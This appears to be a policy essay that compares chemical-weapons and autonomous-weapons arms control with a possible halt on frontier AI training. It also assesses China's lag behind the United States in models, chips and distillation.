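The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and has 193 member states. It too bans chemicals according to their purpose, but it also lists chemicals in schedules so that companies know what to report.

| Chemicals | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest relatives | Sarin, mustard agent | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
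| Schedule 2: ingredients with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard agent | Plants usually report above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |
| Many other organic chemicals | Ordinary industrial products | Plants report, and may face inspection, above 200 tonnes a year |

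A new member declares its weapons, its former weapons factories and the civilian plants that the thresholds cover. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then monitor weapons sites continuously while the weapons are destroyed, and visit a selection of civilian plants. Before the pandemic, they carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 plants were subject to inspection. If every plant were equally likely to be chosen, each would be inspected about once in twenty years, though riskier plants are inspected more often.

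Routine inspections cover only what a state has declared. For everything else the treaty provides challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may cover equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. It gets at least 12 hours' notice and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team in. That gives a cheating state about five days to clean up, although inspectors can watch the exits for much of that time and traces of nerve agent are hard to remove.

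No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), which covers the period to July 2025. Governments have asked for improvised missions instead, including in Britain, Germany and Syria. At the end of May 2025, 51 members had yet to name an airport or other entry point for inspectors, a basic arrangement for a surprise visit. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence and invites a challenge in return. It also risks a search that finds nothing and appears to clear the suspect.

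Syria is the worst example of a false declaration. It joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 under threat of American attack, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of everything it declared. In 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for sarin attacks in 2017, so the government had either hidden some sarin or made more, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out. Russia shielded Syria, and in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who had used the weapons. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions with the help of the government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

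### How chemical companies came to support inspection

The chemical industry had good reason to dislike the treaty. Few of its firms made weapons, but thousands would have to fill in forms and admit foreign inspectors who might learn their processes. By the mid-1980s, however, the industry also needed to repair its reputation. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984, and Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for the chemical weapons it was using against Iran.

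American, European and Japanese trade associations started advising the negotiators, and from the late 1980s companies hosted trial inspections that showed what inspectors needed to see. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, the chemical industry publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons. In return, companies influenced the reporting thresholds, the confidentiality rules and the host's right to cover sensitive equipment.

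The treaty also made staying out expensive, because members restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American chemical trade association warned that rejection could cost its members about $600 million a year in exports. Drug companies faced no such penalty in 2001. The other difference is that chemical firms earned almost nothing from the banned product, so inspection was the only real burden the ban placed on them.

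### Russia's stockpile and Novichok

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons at seven depots, the largest stockpile of any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It missed the original 2007 deadline for destroying them and the extended deadline of 2012. The United States, Germany and others paid for part of the destruction. On 27 September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The United States did not finish destroying its own stockpile until July 2023.

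Russia gave up a large arsenal of these weapons under inspection, but it did not rely on them. They were bulky, ageing and expensive to guard, and Soviet planners had already lost interest in them. A senior General Staff officer whom Zilinskas quotes called them a secondary means of fighting that nuclear weapons had made unimportant.

Less than six months later, on 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s. Russia had never declared them, and the treaty's schedules did not list them. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the agent.

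OPCW experts took their own samples and confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, adding that it was very pure. They had no mandate to say who had made it. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denied having any such programme, suggested that Britain or several other countries might have produced the poison, and demanded a joint investigation. The OPCW's Executive Council rejected that demand in April 2018, and China was one of the five countries that supported Russia.

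In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and recovered in a Berlin hospital. The OPCW found a Novichok nerve agent in samples taken from him. Members had added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 that June, with Russia's agreement, but this one differed slightly from the chemicals listed. It was still illegal, because the treaty bans any poison meant for harm. Russia said it had seen no evidence of a crime. When 45 states sent it formal questions in 2021, it replied with questions of its own.

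None of those states asked for a challenge inspection. They would have had to guess which Russian building to search, because a few grams of nerve agent need only a well-equipped laboratory, unlike the 40,000 tonnes once stored in seven depots. Since 2022 Ukraine and its allies have also accused Russian troops of using tear gas and other chemicals on the battlefield, which Russia denies. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* described Russia's use of prohibited chemicals as "habitual". Members voted Russia off the Executive Council in 2023, but it remains in the treaty.

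### China in both bans

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and says it has never had biological weapons. The US government has long suspected otherwise but has published little evidence. China has a strong historical reason to support both bans, since Japanese forces used germs and poison gas against it in the 1930s and 1940s.

China had three main aims in the chemical weapons negotiations. It wanted the countries with large stockpiles to destroy them first, and any state that had left chemical weapons on foreign soil to pay for removing them. It also wanted protection against abuse of challenge inspections, preferably by requiring the Executive Council to vote before any inspection could begin. It won the clause on abandoned weapons but largely lost on inspections, which go ahead unless the Council stops them. Four years later, China helped to secure a rule in the nuclear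 test ban that inspections need the approval of that treaty's own council.

An incident in 1993 seemed to justify China's worry. American intelligence claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of pressure, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port. The search found no such ingredients, and the United States did not apologise. China ratified the convention anyway in April 1997, just before the convention took effect. Membership gave China a seat on the Council and protected its chemical trade.

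China declared that it had once produced chemical weapons but no longer had any, and OPCW inspectors have visited its chemical plants hundreds of times. These visits are the best evidence that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors at commercially sensitive sites. But the plants were civilian, the visits were limited, and every other member with a large chemical industry accepted the same inspections.

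China's main complaint concerns the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western suppliers that has coordinated export controls on chemicals and equipment since 1985. China argues that treaty members who accept inspection should be free to trade, and that a private club should not decide who gets the technology. Yet in 2002, after the United States had penalised Chinese firms for sales to Iran, China adopted export rules much like the group's. China seems to object less to the controls than to having no say in them, and it could make the same argument about chips if the United States kept its export restrictions during a halt.

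The clause on abandoned weapons still requires Japan to clear the chemical munitions its army left in China. Japan estimates that there were several hundred thousand, while China puts the number at two million. In 2003 leaking mustard agent killed one man and injured more than 40 people in the city of Qiqihar. The original deadline was 2007, and after repeated extensions the two governments set a target of clearing most of the weapons by 2027. China has complained at each delay but has kept working with Japan under the treaty.

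### How far the bans fit AI

Like both technologies, AI has many peaceful uses that look much like the forbidden ones. The chemical treaty handles this by combining a broad ban based on purpose with lists of chemicals and quantity thresholds. A cap on training compute would work like one of those thresholds. It would be clear enough for companies to follow, but developers could work around it, much as Soviet chemists designed agents that were not on any list.

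The comparison with chemical weapons holds only partly for hidden sites. The data centres used for the largest training runs are like Russia's seven chemical weapons depots, which are harder to hide than a nerve-agent laboratory. But research into better methods, and the use of a copied model, could go on in ordinary offices. If Russia behaved under an AI treaty as it has under the chemical one, it would close the large sites on schedule and keep some of the small ones.

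Chemical and biological weapons also carried a stigma long before governments agreed to give them up. The Geneva Protocol banned their use in war in 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War. Frontier AI has no such stigma. Hundreds of millions of people use its products, and governments don't consider it marginal. Low military value can be overstated as a reason governments accepted the weapons bans, at least for biological weapons, since Meselson calls their supposed ineffectiveness a myth and the Soviet Union treated them as effective for two decades. But no great power built its economy around chemical or biological weapons. Unlike the ban on chemical weapons for chemical firms, a halt would restrict AI companies' main business.

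Nixon's renunciation is an awkward precedent for those who want America to halt AI development first. It helped make a treaty possible, but it did not persuade Moscow to stop, and at least some Soviet officials treated it as a trick. Foreign visitors to an idle American data centre might be unconvinced too, as the Soviet health minister was in 1972.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, rather than from satellites or inspectors, seventeen years after Moscow signed the ban. Monitoring of an AI halt might likewise depend on engineers willing to report their employers. American AI staff already write open letters about the risks of their work. Their counterparts in a secret Russian or Chinese project would face a risk closer to Pasechnik's, so a halt that relied on insiders would be easier to check in the United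 States than in Russia or China.

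## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

Governments have also spent more than a decade discussing limits on AI in weapons and in the systems that control nuclear forces. Russia has opposed new rules at nearly every stage. China says it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that hardly any weapon would qualify. The United States has voted against Russia in some years and with it in others.

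### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone that a soldier steers and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

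Most of the talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a group of governmental experts. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked progress towards binding rules at the December 2021 review conference.

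Governments can get around the rule in two ways. A majority of members can convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the latest review conference. By September 2026, 70 members, just over half, wanted to move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Governments can also write a separate treaty outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty. A ban on mines can still do some good without them, but a halt on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China.

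### China's narrow definition

In April 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It then made clear that the ban would not cover developing them. A Chinese position paper from the same month listed five features that define such a weapon:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
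- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what humans expect.

Many governments would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it flew to an area, recognised tanks with its camera and attacked one without human approval. China's definition excludes such a drone because it attacks only tanks, and an abort button would also exempt it. A weapon that attacked regardless of target would already break the laws of war. In 2022 China reused much the same criteria to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it treated others as acceptable if they stayed under human control.

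A reasonable argument for a narrow ban is that large armies might sign it. A ban on use alone has precedents in the Geneva Protocol, which let states keep poison gas, and in China's own no-first-use pledge, which does not limit the size of its nuclear arsenal. But China's proposal would let it take credit for supporting a ban while its arms makers carried on as before.

### Russia's arguments and its procedural objections

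Russia argues that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before attacking, whatever weapon they use. Russia also argues that automation can make attacks more accurate. In a 2017 paper, it said that regulation was premature because no working fully autonomous weapons existed. It also said that weapons rules might hold back civilian progress, because military and civilian autonomous systems use the same technology.

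The point about existing law deserves consideration, and other governments make it too. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that an army may struggle to obey the rules if it cannot predict or limit what its weapon does. The claim that regulation is premature has become harder to defend. At the November 2026 conference, a Brazilian delegate said that armies already use these weapons and that new rules would come late, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026).

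Russia has also slowed the talks by contesting how they are run. In March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine, it refused to approve the expert group's agenda, so the delegates could meet only informally. When the General Assembly debated the subject in 2023, Russia objected that a resolution there would undermine the group in Geneva, according to a UN summary. Russia can block any decision in the Geneva group by itself, but it cannot block a General Assembly resolution that has majority support. Its preference for the Geneva group therefore resembles the Soviet defence of the Security Council veto during the Baruch talks.

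### Votes on autonomous weapons

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and none of those on autonomous weapons restricts any weapon. The table gives the votes of the full Assembly. The country votes for 2023 and 2024 come from the UN General Assembly's records for those years, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Those for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

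| Date | Main request | For–against–abstaining | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 152–4–11 | Against | Abstained | For |
| 2 December 2024 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 | 166–3–15 | Against | Abstained | For |
| 1 December 2025 | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to negotiations | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

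In 2023 Russia voted against a text that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, so it was objecting to more than the details of a particular ban. The United States changed its vote after Trump returned to office, but the 2025 text also went further, so both may have contributed to the change.

In 2024 Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states switched from voting for the resolution to abstaining. They gave no joint reason, but Ukraine is fighting Russia and the others fear they will have to. Russia's refusal to accept limits may have made them more cautious about accepting limits themselves.

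In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another resolution calling for negotiations. The Red Cross said that 163 states supported it, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but did not list each state's vote.

### The review conference of November 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement but did not decide whether the agreement should be binding, its chairman told a preparatory meeting (UN Transcripts, 2026). American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reported.

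Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations and finishing them within a year. The United States suggested taking five years just to agree on a mandate. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*.

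The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to draw up an agreement by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the members chose a weaker verb.

Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had sought a compromise, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian account of the newspaper's report. The United States still resisted a binding treaty, although it told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China was among the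 countries that supported a new protocol or said they were open to one.

Russia's tactics caused the lost meetings and probably some of the weak wording. Even without them, the American objection would have been enough to block a binding mandate under the consensus rule. The rule also makes it hard to know how sincere the other governments were. China could say it was open to a protocol without expecting to be bound by one, because it knew Russia would stop it, so the statement does not show whether China would have accepted a protocol.

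### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications are the sensors, links and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a launch. Many experts, including former military officers, fear that false or corrupted data could mislead an AI in this system and cause a hasty or mistaken launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

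On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said so publicly before. The two leaders also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither statement defined its terms, set a deadline or included a way to verify compliance. The statement on nuclear weapons would be hard to verify because outsiders cannot inspect a launch decision before it happens, and inspecting the software behind it would reveal some of a country's most sensitive secrets.

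A year later the General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States voted against the resolution, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The next table compares that vote with two on military AI in general. For those two, the UN summaries list only the states that opposed or abstained, so a state not listed either voted for the text or did not vote. The 2024 result comes from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

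| Vote | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2024 | Military AI in general | 165–2–6 | Against | For or not voting | For or not voting |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | Against | For or not voting | Against |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

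Britain and France also opposed the nuclear resolution, although they and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear use. A vote against it is therefore poor evidence that a government wants to let machines launch missiles. The resolution went further than the Lima statement because it covered the whole command system, not only the final decision. It also gave countries without nuclear weapons a say in how the nuclear powers run their forces. Russia, Britain, France and the United States may have voted the same way because they objected to giving them this say, though this is an inference from the votes.

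Russia has an extra reason for caution. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system meant to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. Russian officers have said that it still works.

The 2025 resolution put the subject on the agenda of the General Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The Assembly would vote on any successor resolution at that session.

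### The summits on responsible military AI

Since 2023 a smaller group of governments has met outside the United Nations to agree on principles for military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023 and did not invite Russia because of the war in Ukraine. China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a general call for responsible use.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The United States signed it. China sent a delegation but did not sign, and Russia was again absent. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

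None of these documents was binding, so China's refusals in Seoul and A Coruña cannot have been about inspections or penalties. It signed the vaguest text and declined the more specific ones, which fits its preference in Geneva for rules that do not restrict its own programmes. Russia's absence is weaker evidence of its position, because the hosts had not invited it.

### From weapons to model training

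Russia could reject every limit on autonomous weapons proposed in Geneva while it is at war and still accept a cap on the largest training runs for civilian AI models. It uses drones in Ukraine every day, and a small chip inside a drone can run software that recognises vehicles. Developers can train such software with a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model needs, so the cap would barely affect it.

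However, the two subjects are increasingly connected. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. As armies rely more on advanced models to find targets and plan attacks, Russian and Chinese officers will increasingly see a limit on training as a limit on weapons.

Russia's recent diplomacy on civilian AI is more direct evidence, and it does not suggest that Russia favours restraint. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The text excludes military uses. Its sponsors want developing countries to have wider access to the technology and oppose its monopolisation by a few companies and states.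 Russia could denounce a halt on the same grounds if the halt left the best models in American hands.

China's conduct suggests a different risk for anyone drafting a halt. Beijing might readily endorse a ban on superintelligence if the definition covered only systems that were, for example, wholly beyond human control. Chinese companies could then keep training more capable models by saying that theirs were controllable. Beijing has not proposed such a definition; this is an extrapolation from its 2018 list. A numerical limit on training compute would leave less room for that argument.

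The choice of forum would matter especially for Russia. In Geneva it is one of 128 members, and blocking a decision is the surest way to make the others negotiate with it. If Moscow accepted nuclear limits partly for status, a small negotiation that included Russia would have a better chance of winning its agreement than a conference of all states.

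## China's place in AI and what a halt would do to it

A halt would stop China's AI companies from building better models, whereas the rules on autonomous weapons that China has supported would hardly restrain its arms makers. How much China would lose depends on how far it trails the United States and whether it could expect to catch up.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top model on the index has been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by a shorter four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

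The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so four months of progress should be worth about 5 points. That is roughly the step from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its GPT-5.5. Yet Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points for the same open-weight models, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months of progress. Four of its scores help to explain the mismatch:

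| Model | Developer | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, United States | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI, United States | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI, United States | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

Google had passed Kimi K2.6's score five months before Moonshot released it. On its release day K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and three days later it was nearly 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. A lag in months depends on when the leader had the follower's present ability, while a gap in points depends on what the leader can do now. Companies also release models at uneven intervals, so the lag changes with the choice of American model for comparison, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

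The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg's analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3%. These percentages can mislead when scores are near the top of the scale. If two models score 90 and 93 out of 100, the gap is about 3%, but the better model makes 30% fewer mistakes.

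The measured lag also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu, at six to seven months. The two ranges overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show that China fell further behind.

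By late November there was better evidence that the gap had widened. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). In June the corresponding scores had been 60 and 51, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which accounts for some of the difference. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could now be as long as nine months.

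The usual figures for the gap seem too low, for two reasons. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also hold back their strongest models for longer before release, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap to account for this.

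On 26 September Trump claimed that the US led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He didn't explain how he got that figure, and his former AI adviser, David Sacks, has put the lead at six to nine months. Sacks's range seems to fit the evidence for late 2026 best, though a year is possible if private tests and unreleased models should be given a lot of weight.

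### Chips and electricity

China's main problem is a shortage of computing power. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, which would mean China has about 6% of their combined total and a slightly smaller share of the world's.

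American export rules are one cause. The US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, could sell China its H200, a generation behind its best. Chinese companies also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. By late November 2026 the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases because it could not get enough chips.

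A lack of money also limits China's computing power. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Lifting the export rules would therefore shrink the gap in computing power without closing it.

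China makes its own AI chips, but they are fewer and worse. An older forecast, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, says that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. To catch up fully, SMIC would need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. The forecast concluded that Chinese chips would come too late to matter by 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but he wants to sell to Chinese customers. Chris McGuire, a former American official, disputes Huang's claim in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

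The restrictions also push China to become self-sufficient, as Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) points out. DeepSeek, whose cheap model alarmed American investors in January 2025, is rewriting its software to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

China has an advantage in electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is useless for AI without chips and memory, as Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips at a tolerable cost, but it does not give them more chips.

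### What Chinese models owe to American ones

China is less far behind than would be expected with a sixteenth of the computing power, partly because of its skilled researchers and partly because of copying.

CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, explains that in distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models. Distillation saves a follower much of the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The follower can train on the successful answers without paying to generate the failed ones.

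DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows how well the method works, but it isn't evidence about copying from American models.

Most of the evidence of copying comes from the American companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It blamed the Chinese technology group Alibaba for 151 million exchanges, aimed largely at software engineering. Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it competes with these firms and argues for tighter chip controls in a post about two scenarios for 2028. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this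 is weak evidence because they could have picked up those names from ordinary web pages.

Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. Beijing has rejected the American accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

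The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much copying helps China. Based on the past relation between computing power and capability, it estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a lead close to the one Epoch observes. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk admits that there is little evidence for the distillation figure.

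Followers also learn from published research, from staff who change jobs, and from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk adds that specialised training data becomes much cheaper a few months after the leaders buy it. It calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader.

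American companies are now trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. It expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude, and a user who has the model write software can see every step it takes, even with the reasoning hidden. If the defences keep working, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year, which would also test the estimate of 6.5 months.

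### If the United States halts alone

If only American companies stopped, today's gap would matter less than how fast Chinese companies could advance without new American models to follow, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. If China started 8 points behind on Epoch's index and advanced at the recent American pace of 14 points a year, it would catch up in about seven months. At half that pace, it would take about 14 months.

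Chinese developers might move quickly at first, because they could keep distilling existing American models. They would probably slow down as they caught up and had nothing left to copy. A six-month American halt would therefore probably preserve some of the American lead, but a two-year halt probably would not. China would gain from a long American halt if it kept developing frontier AI and could get enough chips.

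The United States would lose less of its lead from a slowdown than from a halt. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth a 13-month lead, each of the four doublings is worth about three months. On that rough assumption, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only three months of their lead. They could also keep finished models in-house for six more months, so Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the United States could slow down without a deal and probably stay ahead.

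Amodei writes in his September essay that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Qian replies that nobody in Washington seems to know how large a lead would be enough. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejecting the belief that China would keep racing if America slowed.

### If China halts alone

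A Chinese halt would benefit American companies. If they kept up their recent pace for a year, the gap on Epoch's index would grow from 8 points to 22, and China's lag from about seven months to 19. Chinese firms that sell models abroad would lose customers as their models became outdated.

China could recover some of this afterwards by distilling the newer American models, if it could still access them. American export rules and defences against distillation resemble a mild version of this case, since they aim to slow China down without its consent. Beijing may see them this way, though that is an inference.

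### If both halt training

If the United States and China both stopped training new models and froze the use of their best ones at today's level, the United States would keep its current lead. Like the laggard in the payoff example, China would gain if its leaders expected the gap to widen without a halt and lose if they expected it to close.

A cap on training compute would restrict China less than a complete freeze would. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, and that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it calls the second figure speculative. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI could not repeat its Grok 4 run, but Moonshot could train a model with about 17 times as much compute as K2.5. Distillation needs little compute, so Chinese developers could use it to approach the American level without breaking the cap.

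The length of the halt also matters. If Chinese chipmakers used the time to cut the American advantage from sixteenfold to eightfold, China would be about three months closer to the United States when development resumed, by the same rough rule. If American companies kept adding chips faster than Chinese ones did, China would be further behind.

### If training stops but use continues

Governments would find it hard to freeze products already in wide use, so a halt would more likely stop companies from training new models but let them keep selling existing ones. Companies would then compete on price and service instead of on new models.

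That might suit China, whose companies already offer cheap, open-weight models across the developing world. Daniel Remler of CNAS thinks this could matter as much as who builds the most powerful model. He warns that America could keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world if customers find it hard to switch later, as ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026) reports. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, urges China to pursue this strategy and win over other countries with low prices, "even at a loss if necessary".

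However, running models also takes chips, and American companies have far more of them. Those companies could serve more customers and run each model longer on hard problems, which often improves its answers. China's cheap electricity would help it more in running models than in a race to train them, because power is a large part of the cost of running them. China would gain most if buyers cared mainly about price, and the United States would gain most if buyers wanted the best answers or if chips were scarce.

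### The case for being second

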